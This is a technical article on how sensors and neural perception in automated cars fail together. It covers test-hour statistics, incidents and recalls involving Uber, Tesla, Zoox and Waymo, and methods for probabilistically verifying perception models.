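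Weather and airborne particles are the clearest example of conditions that can impair several sensors at once. Fog droplets scatter light, which reduces camera contrast and weakens lidar pulses in both directions. Radar is largely unaffected because its waves are much longer. Smoke and dust can disturb all three sensors by reducing camera contrast and adding false points or unwanted echoes to lidar and radar data. Rain and snow can also affect all three, partly because water or ice on a radar's protective cover absorbs its signal. Radar therefore provides useful diversity in fog, but less in heavy spray or when mud covers the front of the car.

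*Calibration* faults are harder to notice. To combine data from its sensors, a car needs the exact position and orientation of each one. Vibration can shift a sensor, and temperature changes can alter its measurements. If the shift is gradual, the car keeps operating while the sensors' readings diverge. A channel that combines radar and lidar may then place an obstacle in the wrong lane or treat one obstacle as two.

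Timing errors have similar effects. If a car is approaching an obstacle at 30 metres per second and a sensor's timestamps are wrong by a tenth of a second, the estimated distance is wrong by 3 metres. Possenti and colleagues class timing errors as software faults because they arise in the sensor's built-in software. Two channels with entirely different sensors may still share a clock or calibration procedure, so one mistake can affect both.

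Some shared causes last much longer than others. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, distinguish causes that last a few seconds, such as low sun, a gust of rain or an object that reflects little light, from weather that lasts minutes or hours. The short causes produce runs of errors in successive measurements, while the weather changes how often such runs begin. The distinction matters because driver-assistance systems usually wait for several consistent measurements before they act, so a single error rarely does harm. Berk and colleagues therefore calculate the rate of runs of a given length:

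rate of at least j errors in a row = rate of at least j − 1 in a row × P(another error | j − 1 in a row).

If errors were independent, the last factor would be the ordinary error rate, and long runs of errors would almost never happen. When low sun shines into the lens, that factor may be close to 1.

The taxonomy stops where the sensor's data enters the perception network, so it leaves out causes that arise in training. Suppose people label obstacles in camera images, and developers use those labels to train both a camera network and a lidar network. If the labellers overlook pedestrians in dark clothing, both networks learn to treat such pedestrians as background, even though the lidar may have measured them clearly. The same happens if a type of obstacle never appears in the recorded drives. Separate sensors do not help with either problem unless the developers also separate the labelling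 and the data collection.

*Synergistic* faults arise when two or more causes interact. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a small crack in a camera lens that lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters light in a complicated, changing pattern. In another of their examples, a car might tolerate either fog or a slight misalignment between camera and lidar, but the two together can prevent it from matching the sensors' detections. A lidar with an unbalanced scanning mechanism may also develop irregular blind spots in fog. Possenti and colleagues warn that such patterns can look like ordinary variation in the scene, and that the usual fault detectors may miss them.

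They derived these combinations by reasoning about single faults, not from field records, so the list does not show how often such faults occur. It still shows why testing one fault at a time is insufficient. Possenti and colleagues released software with 94 routines that add artificial faults to recorded sensor data. The 38 routines that simulate single camera faults could be paired in 703 ways, but the software includes only three camera combinations. It also processes camera, lidar and radar data separately, so studying a shared cause requires adding matching faults to each sensor's recording.

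### How much testing would show independence?

Berk and colleagues calculated how correlation between sensors affects the amount of test driving needed. Their hypothetical system has three identical sensors that take a majority vote 20 times a second, and its target is at most one dangerous error in 10 million hours. They assumed almost no prior knowledge of the error rate and asked how many error-free hours would make it 95% probable that the system meets the target.

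A single sensor would need 19.2 million hours of testing. If the three sensors err independently, 40 hours are enough, because each can err as often as once in 20 hours and their errors will still almost never fall in the same twentieth of a second. With a correlation of 1 in 10,000, the test takes up to 5,900 hours. With a correlation of 1 in 100, the same model gives more than half a million hours, and if the sensors share all their errors, it gives 19.2 million again.

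When errors are rare, the correlation is almost exactly the probability that a second sensor errs given that the first one has. With a correlation of 1 in 100,000, a sensor shares only one in 100,000 of its errors with any given other sensor. If each sensor errs once in 10 million hours, this overlap makes the vote fail 7 million times as often as it would under independence. The system would still fail only about once in 300 billion hours. But an engineer who assumed independence to use much less reliable sensors would not have this safety margin.

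Gottschalk and colleagues reach similar conclusions for neural networks. By their most favourable estimate, showing directly that a car's vision is safe enough would require 1.5 trillion images, which would cost €1.16 trillion to label, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. With two independent networks, 52 million images would be enough. A correlation of just 0.01 would raise that number to 37 billion, and all the correlations they measured between networks with normal accuracy were far higher.

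Testers therefore need to show that the correlation is extremely low, which takes about as much data as redundancy was supposed to let them avoid collecting. Suppose two channels each fail once in 10,000 hours and testers drive 30,000 hours. They can expect about three failures of each channel. If the channels share 1% of their failures, the expected number of joint failures is 0.03, so there is a 97% chance of seeing none. A test long enough to check each channel thus gives almost no evidence about whether they fail together. Ruling out a 1% overlap would take about 3 million hours without a joint failure. Showing that joint failures occur less than once in 100 million hours would take 300 million hours, the same as testing the whole car directly.

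Gottschalk and colleagues derive this result in general form. Let p be the highest acceptable failure probability for the whole system. Two networks may then each fail with probability √p, provided that the correlation between their errors is also no larger than about √p. But the uncertainty in a correlation measured on N images shrinks only as 1/√N. To show that the correlation is below √p, testers therefore need

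N ≥ z²/p,

where z depends on the required confidence, and z² ranges from about 3 to 14 in their calculation. A direct test of the whole system needs between about 3/p and 9/p. Berk and colleagues had anticipated the difficulty in 2017, when they wrote that the problem shifts to demonstrating a low correlation and that this would probably require more testing.

Joint failures are also hard to recognise. If the camera detects an obstacle and the lidar does not, the car can record the disagreement for engineers to investigate. If both miss the obstacle, nothing in the car's own data marks the moment as a failure unless there is a collision or a driver intervenes. To find such failures, engineers have to compare the recordings with an independent record of what was there. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that labelling one image by hand takes between 5 and 90 minutes. They mention stronger networks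 as a cheaper source of labels, but if those networks share the tested networks' blind spots, their labels will omit the same obstacles and the comparison will not reveal the joint failures.

The test drives also have to match the conditions in which customers will drive. Berk and colleagues divide their 19.2 million hours according to the local weather, with 960,000 hours in snow in their example. A sensor tested in a sunny region might need a different mix of test hours elsewhere. A software update to one channel can also change which obstacles that channel misses, so earlier evidence about joint failures may no longer apply, even if the other channel stays the same. Mobileye, however, presents the ability to validate such an update on a small data set as a benefit of separate channels.

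Testers need fewer obstacles to observe joint misses if they concentrate on conditions in which they expect shared failures. In the previous section's fog example, fog accounted for 1% of obstacles but 99% of joint misses. Observing 100 joint misses would take about 4 million obstacles in ordinary driving, but only about 40,000 in fog. These tests can measure how badly a known cause affects two channels together. To calculate an overall failure rate, testers must also know how often the condition occurs. The method gives no estimate for causes that nobody has thought to test.

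## What do autonomous-vehicle incidents show about shared perception failures?

Incidents on public roads can reveal shared causes of perception failure that nobody thought to test for. They are less useful for measuring how common these causes are, because a perception error usually becomes public only after a crash or a recall. Two US agencies produce most of the evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and makes recommendations.

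### Wrong predictions in successive frames

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by an automated test car. The NTSB's 2019 accident report includes a log of how the car's software interpreted her in the seconds before impact, and few public records show perception errors in such detail.

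The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. Hard braking would have stopped it in roughly 30 metres. The software labelled her a vehicle, switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later changed to "bicycle", but never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

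Changing the label repeatedly did more harm than any single wrong label. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting where it would go. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane. It predicted that she would be fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

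Under a model that counts missed detections, most of these frames are successes, since the car detected something for more than five seconds. But the software evaluated the predicate that mattered, "an object is about to enter the car's path", as false almost until the end. If it had made ten independent predictions a second for four seconds, each with a 50% chance of being right, all forty would be wrong about once in a trillion times. The changing labels made the errors look varied, but they all led to the same wrong prediction because they came from the same design.

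The crash also involved failures outside perception. Once the software recognised the emergency, it held back hard braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added because of false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

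### A monitor that failed along with the cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and alert the driver. This software is a *monitor*, a check that runs while the car drives and warns or intervenes when a component appears to have failed.

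NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that, in the crashes investigators reviewed, the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. It is unclear from the document whether the same was true of all nine.

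The detector and the monitor therefore failed in the same conditions, which shared cameras would explain. When low sun washes out the part of an image that contains a stopped car, the detector finds nothing there. A monitor using the same image has to distinguish a washed-out stretch of road from an empty one, which is what the detector failed to do. The remaining risk depends on how often the monitor fails to raise an alarm when the detector misses something. A monitor that catches 90% of all episodes of poor visibility, but only half of those in which the detector fails, cuts the risk by half instead of by 90%.

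The driver is another safeguard, but partly depends on the monitor. NHTSA wrote in July 2026 that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer detect hazards properly, or that they were responsible for intervening. Sun glare can also impair the driver's vision at the same time as the camera's.

Nine crashes cannot show how often Tesla's monitor fails, because they include only cases in which it failed. Suppose the cameras lose sight of the vehicle ahead 1,000 times, and the monitor warns the driver in time 990 times. The other ten times, both the detector and the monitor fail and the car crashes. Investigators would find the same ten crashes if the cameras lost sight of a vehicle only ten times and the monitor never worked.

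Tesla began developing an updated monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. That suggests a better monitor using the same cameras would not have been enough in the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, it raised concerns about both the original monitor and the update, and said it did not know which cars had the update. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and includes six more recent incidents that may be related. It could provide the basis for a recall, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

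On 2 July, the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Among other things, investigators asked for:

- the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare;
- the numbers of correct warnings, false alarms and missed conditions for both versions of the monitor, and how many of their training examples showed fog, glare or dust;
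- any changes since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the software miss more hazards;
- the reasons for a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

Even complete answers to NHTSA's questions might not show how often the detector and monitor fail together. The agency asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather. It also asked for the monitor's errors, but not how often they coincided with missed obstacles on trips without a crash.

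NHTSA also asked for test records and internal messages related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) speculates that it shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but the title alone is weak evidence for this.

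The same article quotes private messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained why the company removed radar. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar made perception worse. A poor second sensor can cancel the benefit of diversity, as the earlier calculations showed. But Musk's argument concerns average performance, and these crashes happened in conditions that impair cameras. Radar should help most in fog and glare, which affect it little. No public data show whether radar would have detected the vehicles in these crashes.

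Tesla had until 12 August to reply. As far as public reporting shows, NHTSA had neither closed the case nor sought a recall by early December 2026.

### Heavy smoke and an unnamed sensor

Cars with several kinds of sensor can also fail in poor visibility. On 20 June 2026, an empty driverless taxi operated by Amazon's Zoox drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where nobody had yet put out traffic cones. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed out.

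Zoox recalled the software on all 105 affected robotaxis in July. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Zoox left the space for the cause blank and did not identify any sensor that failed.

Zoox's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar, radar and heat-sensing cameras, and it would be useful to know which of them still worked. The filing is compatible with three explanations. Smoke may have impaired several sensors at once. The sensors may have recorded the smoke well enough, but the software had not learned to recognise it as a hazard. Or the software may have recognised the smoke but lacked a suitable rule for responding to it. Only the first explanation would be a shared sensor failure.

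Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but it concluded from this one event that all 105 cars had the defect, because they ran the same software. It released new software to the fleet on 15 July, less than four weeks after the incident.

### One defect in a whole fleet

Manufacturers estimate on recall forms what percentage of vehicles have the defect. The estimate may be small for a badly made mechanical part. Zoox entered 100%, and so did Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, when it recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 for driving into freeway construction zones.

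*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with NHTSA for that recall, describes tightly clustered incidents. One car entered a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Those 13 incidents occurred over 38 days, or about one every three days. If they had occurred independently at that rate, the probability of seven or more on any given day would be about 1 in 12 million.

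Such clusters occur only when vehicles encounter the same condition and have the same weakness. Many vehicles may pass the same closure, but human drivers differ, so one driver's mistake is weak evidence that the next driver will make it. Waymo's cars all interpret the cones with the same software, so they share its weaknesses.

Waymo began installing a correction on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The correction was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that its cars would enter planned construction zones less often. Advance information about closures is useful because it need not come from the car's sensors, but it doesn't cover unannounced closures.

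The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the incidents behind the decision included three cars entering the same closure on Highway 101. Waymo then suspended freeway driving elsewhere and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, but it was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November. An update can correct a shared defect in thousands of cars within days, but anything it fails to correct remains in all of them.

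Some fleet-wide defects are in planning rather than perception. In a *perception fault*, the software gets a predicate wrong, such as "this lane is open". In a *planning fault*, the predicate is right but the car responds badly. The difference matters for formal guarantees because a shield with a suitable rule can prevent a planning fault, but it cannot act on a lane closure that the perception component has not reported.

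Waymo's recent recalls include both kinds. The entries on school buses and flooding draw on Waymo's filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The entry on manual traffic control draws on Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

| Recall | What the cars did | Likely fault |
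|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped or began to stop for a bus, then set off before it had switched off its red lights or retracted its stop arm | Planning |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Detected water that might be impassable, slowed down, but did not stop | Planning |
| Construction zones, June 2026: Phoenix | Drove past ramp-closure signs without recognising them | Perception |
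| Construction zones, June 2026: Bay Area | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Perception, planning or both |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Followed a police officer's directions, then temporarily lost sight of the officer; a collision followed | Unclear |

Waymo says that in the Bay Area incidents its software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If a car recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid another hazard, the fault was in planning rather than perception, so counting all 13 entries as perception failures would overstate the evidence.

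The manual traffic control case is hard to classify for another reason. A passing truck can block the camera's view of an officer, so the software has to retain the officer's instruction until the officer is visible again. If the software discards the instruction too soon, the fault lies somewhere between tracking and planning. As in Tempe, the difficulty is carrying information from one frame to the next.

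Planning faults can also persist after a software update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix for school-bus violations had worked, because most of the recorded violations happened after the company said it had installed the fix. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 vehicles.

### What crash reports leave out

Much of the public record comes from NHTSA's *Standing General Order*, in force since 2021. It requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system such as FSD, was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Reports give the time and place, the car's speed, the weather and lighting, any injuries, and a short description of the crash. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep some of this confidential.

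The order does not require a record of which sensors detected the obstacle. It also does not cover the many perception errors that cause no crash because the road happens to be empty or a driver takes over. Waymo reported no collisions in the closed-lane incidents behind its November recall, so a database of crashes would contain none of them.

Some crashes are also missing from the data or reported late. NHTSA cautions that some companies' cars transmit crash data automatically, while other companies may depend on customer complaints to learn about crashes. In the FSD investigation, Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The agency's documents list Standing General Order numbers for only seven of the nine crashes. Tesla reported the fatal crash of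 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024.

Even a reported crash may reveal little about perception. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash near Vineland, New Jersey. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, but the data contained redactions. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey said that Tesla's safety claims for FSD had exposed "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data collection (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

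The most serious omission for estimating shared failures is *exposure*, the distance driven in each set of conditions. A crash report records whether there was fog, but nobody reports how many miles cars drove in fog without crashing. If poor visibility accounted for 0.1% of FSD's mileage, nine crashes would imply a crash rate ten times as high as if it accounted for 1%. Without the mileage, researchers cannot compare poor visibility with clear weather, let alone calculate a covariance or a beta factor.

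The record can therefore establish that shared failures happen, and sometimes how, but not how common they are. It also cannot show whether Waymo's combination of sensors shares fewer failures than Tesla's cameras, because the companies' cars drive on different roads and in different weather, and Tesla's FSD has a supervising driver. A full investigation with access to sensor logs, like the one in Tempe, can reveal much more about a single case. The NTSB and NHTSA are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

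### Why average crash rates can still be good

Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on average. According to company figures in TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, they had driven more than 170 million miles autonomously by June 2026, with 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Rivers relays a later figure of a 95% (twentyfold) reduction in serious crashes.

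These rates do not rule out a serious shared weakness. Suppose a fleet has one-thirteenth as many serious crashes per mile as human drivers, but all of them happen in a condition that makes up 1% of its mileage. In that condition, its serious-crash rate would be 7.7 times the human average for all driving. No published figure suggests that Waymo's crashes are concentrated in this way.

Companies also withdraw their cars from conditions the cars handle badly. After the flooding incident in April, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where faster roads were at high risk of flooding, and in November it stopped using freeways. These restrictions make the service safer, but the average then covers only the conditions in which the company still lets its cars drive, so it doesn't measure how they would perform elsewhere.

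At an average of 25 miles per hour, 170 million miles amounts to about 7 million hours. That is ample evidence that the vehicles have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but only about 2% of the test driving needed for the much stricter perception target in the previous section.

An average rate per mile also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Seven cars entering construction zones on seven different days add as much to the average as seven entering on the same day. The second case is more dangerous for road workers, because once one car has made the mistake, another is more likely to make it too. Crash rates broken down by road type, weather and software version, with the mileage for each, would show much more about shared failures than a single average.

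## How do verifiers model a network's errors, and what do the models leave out?

Verifiers model a network's errors from test images, because crash records come too late and contain too little detail to support a guarantee before a car or aircraft goes into service. Analysing the camera and a network with millions of parameters directly is rarely practical, so verifiers replace both with a *perception abstraction*, a small table that gives the probability of each possible estimate in each true state.

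This makes a proof possible, but it also treats every difference between two images of the same state, such as shadows, rain or a dirty lens, as random. The proof then depends on how the model handles that randomness from one frame to the next.

### From labelled images to a probability of failure

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right.

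Verifiers first divide the possible states into a few groups. Păsăreanu and colleagues used five bands of position (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and three of heading (straight, left and right). They defined two failures: leaving the taxiway (straying more than 8 metres from the line) and turning more than 35 degrees away from the line.

Next, they ran the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and heading, and counted its answers. The result is a *confusion matrix*, a table that developers already use to evaluate networks. For heading, it gives these rates:

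| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The third step inserts these rates into a Markov chain. If α(s, ŝ) is the rate at which the network reports ŝ when the true state is s, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

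P(s → s′) = sum of α(s, ŝ) over every estimate ŝ that makes the controller move the aircraft from s to s′.

Finally, a program called a *model checker* computes the probability that such a chain reaches a failure state within a given number of steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues used one called PRISM, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

PRISM multiplies the probabilities of the steps along each possible path to a failure, then adds up the products. For example, suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight. The published rates give a 26.6% chance that the controller turns right, mostly because the network often mistakes "straight" for "left". The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right, and it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again and exceeding the heading limit. Multiplying the two gives about 1%, and the matching path to the left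 adds almost nothing.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time guard that discards an image and takes a new one when the network's activity matches a pattern associated with errors. About 82% of the images passed. Heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76% on the images that passed, and the model's failure probabilities fell.

### A fresh draw for every frame

Multiplying 26.6% by 3.7% is correct only if the second image is drawn independently from all images of its state. But if a shadow made the network misread the first image, the same shadow is probably still in view a moment later, so the probability of a second mistake could be much higher than 3.7%.

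Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that test images are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and they call relaxing this assumption challenging but important. Their chain also treats errors in position and heading as independent, although both estimates come from the same image. They describe this as a simplification that a joint table would remove.

The case for the guard also assumes that images are drawn independently. The guard gives up after ten rejected images in a row, which would happen about once in 30 million steps if rejections were independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat this low probability as evidence that the guard works. But if low sun caused the first rejection, the next nine images would probably be rejected too.

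The effect can be enormous when a car has many chances to see an obstacle. Suppose a network misses an obstacle in 1% of frames, and the car has ten frames in which to detect it. All of the following patterns produce the same confusion matrix, with 99% detections and 1% misses:

| Pattern of misses | Probability of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|
| Every frame is a fresh draw | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10% of approaches are in the dark, where the network misses 10% of frames independently; it misses none in daylight | 10⁻¹¹ |
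| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss 90% of the time | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| The network never detects 1% of obstacles and always detects the rest | 10⁻² |

A verifier who has only the confusion matrix and assumes independent draws will report 10⁻²⁰ in all four cases. In the last case, the true probability is 10⁻², which is 10¹⁸ times as high.

Such runs of errors can cause crashes in real systems. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's software stops tracking the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At a miss rate of 1%, fourteen independent misses in a row would have a probability of 10⁻²⁸, so practically every such crash would come from a persistent cause.

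A confusion matrix doesn't show how long misses last. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* sets both the share of time an object goes undetected and the average length of each gap. It argues that one long gap may matter more than the average error over the same period. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception components, likewise asks engineers to state how they calculate the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors from single-frame error rates. This calculation may differ between operating conditions, because rain, for example, can change how errors in successive frames are related.

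Fresh draws can also make a system look too dangerous. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, modelled a car that must stop beside a pedestrian. In any frame, their network recognises the pedestrian with probability 10/15, reports another object with probability 2/15 and reports nothing with probability 3/15. At the highest starting speed, the car has to slow down in nine successive steps, which it does if the network reports either a pedestrian or an object. It must then recognise the pedestrian in the tenth. With fresh draws, the probability of stopping correctly is

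(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09.

(The paper prints 0.895, which misplaces the decimal point.) If the network gave the same answer throughout the approach, the car would stop correctly 67% of the time. Persistence helps this car because it is a serial system, in which one bad frame is enough to spoil the stop.

Errors can also depend on how dangerous the situation is. *MTBF Model for AVs* estimates a car's collision rate by multiplying its rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision, which assumes the two are independent. In the earlier fog example, fog accounted for 1% of obstacles but half of each detector's misses. If dangerous situations were three times as common in fog, the collision rate would be nearly twice this estimate. The model allows separate calculations for different driving conditions, which would correct the error if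 engineers treated fog as one of them.

### How correlated frames distort confidence intervals

The rates in a confusion matrix are estimates, so careful verifiers put confidence intervals around them. The usual formulas treat every frame as an independent trial. Suppose testers record 100 drives of 100 frames each and find no errors in the 10,000 frames. If the frames were independent, they could say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

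Frames from one drive share the same weather, light and road, however. If any two frames from the same drive have errors with correlation ρ, n frames in drives of m frames each carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. Statisticians call this the *effective sample size*. With a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 frames are worth only 198, and the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 1.5%, fifty times as high.

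This conversion is a rule of thumb, because the exact bound depends on how errors cluster within a drive. The beta-binomial, a common statistical model of clustering, gives a bound of about 0.6%. If errors always affected whole drives, the effective sample size would be the number of drives, 100, and the bound would be 3%. Testers who have seen no errors cannot estimate the correlation from their own data, so they must take it from other tests or assume a value.

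Recording more frames per drive hardly increases the effective sample size. Ten times as many frames from the same 100 drives would raise it from 198 to 200, whereas ten times as many drives would raise it to 1,980. Readers can therefore tell little about the strength of the evidence from a data set's number of images unless its publishers also report how many separate drives, days and places the images come from.

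TaxiNet never mistook "far left" for either position on the right, so the Markov chain gives these mistakes a probability of zero. But only 398 images showed an aircraft on the far left, and even if all 398 were independent, the true rate of these mistakes could be as high as 0.75%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also left unobserved transitions out of their confidence intervals.

### Using a range of error rates

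Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each single rate with a range. They divide the distance to an obstacle into bands and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. They make the intervals wide enough that, with the chosen confidence, all of them contain the true rates at once. Because the detection rate also changes within a band, they fit a smooth curve to the data and widen each interval by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in that band.

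They then build an *interval Markov decision process*, in which the model checker can use the worst rate from each interval at every step. They prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true probability of safety lies within the range the model checker computes.

To test this, they simulated a car with an emergency braking system and a standard object detector, YOLO11. They gathered 181,000 detection results from 500 runs towards a parked car at a constant 6 metres per second. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second and braked when it detected the obstacle, but crashed in 330. The computed range agreed with this result for every band width they tried, while a model with single rates never did.

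The proof assumes that the fitted curve captures how much the detection rate varies within a band. Its confidence intervals also assume that frames are independent. With bands 5 metres wide, each run would contribute roughly nine frames to a band, for a total of about 4,300. If frames from the same run had a correlation of 0.5, those 4,300 frames would provide about as much information as 900 independent ones, and the intervals should be about twice as wide.

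Wider intervals do not account for persistent misses, though. If a network misses 100 of 10,000 independent frames, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Even if the model checker uses 1.2% every time, the computed probability of ten misses in a row is only 6 × 10⁻²⁰. The interval describes uncertainty about the average rate, so more data narrows it even when the rate differs greatly between conditions.

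An interval that included the miss rate in every condition would work better. In the example with dark approaches, it would extend to 10%, and the model checker would report an upper bound of 10⁻¹⁰, which is above the true 10⁻¹¹. But for obstacles that the network never detects, the interval would have to extend to 100%, and the proof would guarantee nothing.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the size of the error in each state instead of its probability, and combines the bounds with an analysis of which states the system can reach. The errors can then depend on each other in any way, as long as they stay within the bounds throughout a run.

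### Adding the lighting to the state

A Markov chain can represent persistent errors if its state includes their cause. To model obstacles that the network never detects, engineers would add a variable to the state that records whether the network can detect the obstacle. The chain would start with a 1% chance that it cannot, and the variable would keep its value in every frame, so the model checker would correctly return 10⁻².

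Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this with lighting in the taxiing system. They divided the images into bright and dark sets and made a confusion matrix for each. TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They then modelled taxiing as a sequence of *scenarios*, each consisting of 20 steps in one kind of light. For comparison, they also built a pooled model that redraws the lighting at every step. The table gives the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight:

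| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Redrawn at every step | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright run and little more than half the correct figure for a dark one. An airport that relied on it might see no reason to stop using the system at dusk. As an average over many runs, however, the figure is not far wrong. If half of all runs were dark throughout, the average would be about 0.29. Errors are so common in this system that it can fail without a long, unlikely sequence of them. Redrawing the conditions makes the estimate far less accurate in the ten-frame example, where a crash requires every frame to fail.

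Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for lighting that changes in an unpredictable order. If each scenario fails with probability at most ε, and a scenario that doesn't fail leaves the aircraft in a suitable range of positions for the next, k scenarios fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The bound holds however often the light changes between scenarios. For the taxiing system, ε is 0.306, so the bound reaches 84% after five scenarios. Watson and colleagues advise treating their high failure probabilities with caution because the models are coarse.

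Within each scenario, Watson and colleagues still treat every image as an independent draw, assuming that the lighting and the aircraft's state fully determine the probability of each estimate. A smudge on the lens or a confusing mark on the taxiway breaks this assumption if it stays in view for several frames. An expert also has to list the relevant conditions in advance, and for cars the list could be long. *PEM* (2023), a paper on simulating perception errors, lists an object's colour and material, other objects that hide it, and the areas each sensor covers.

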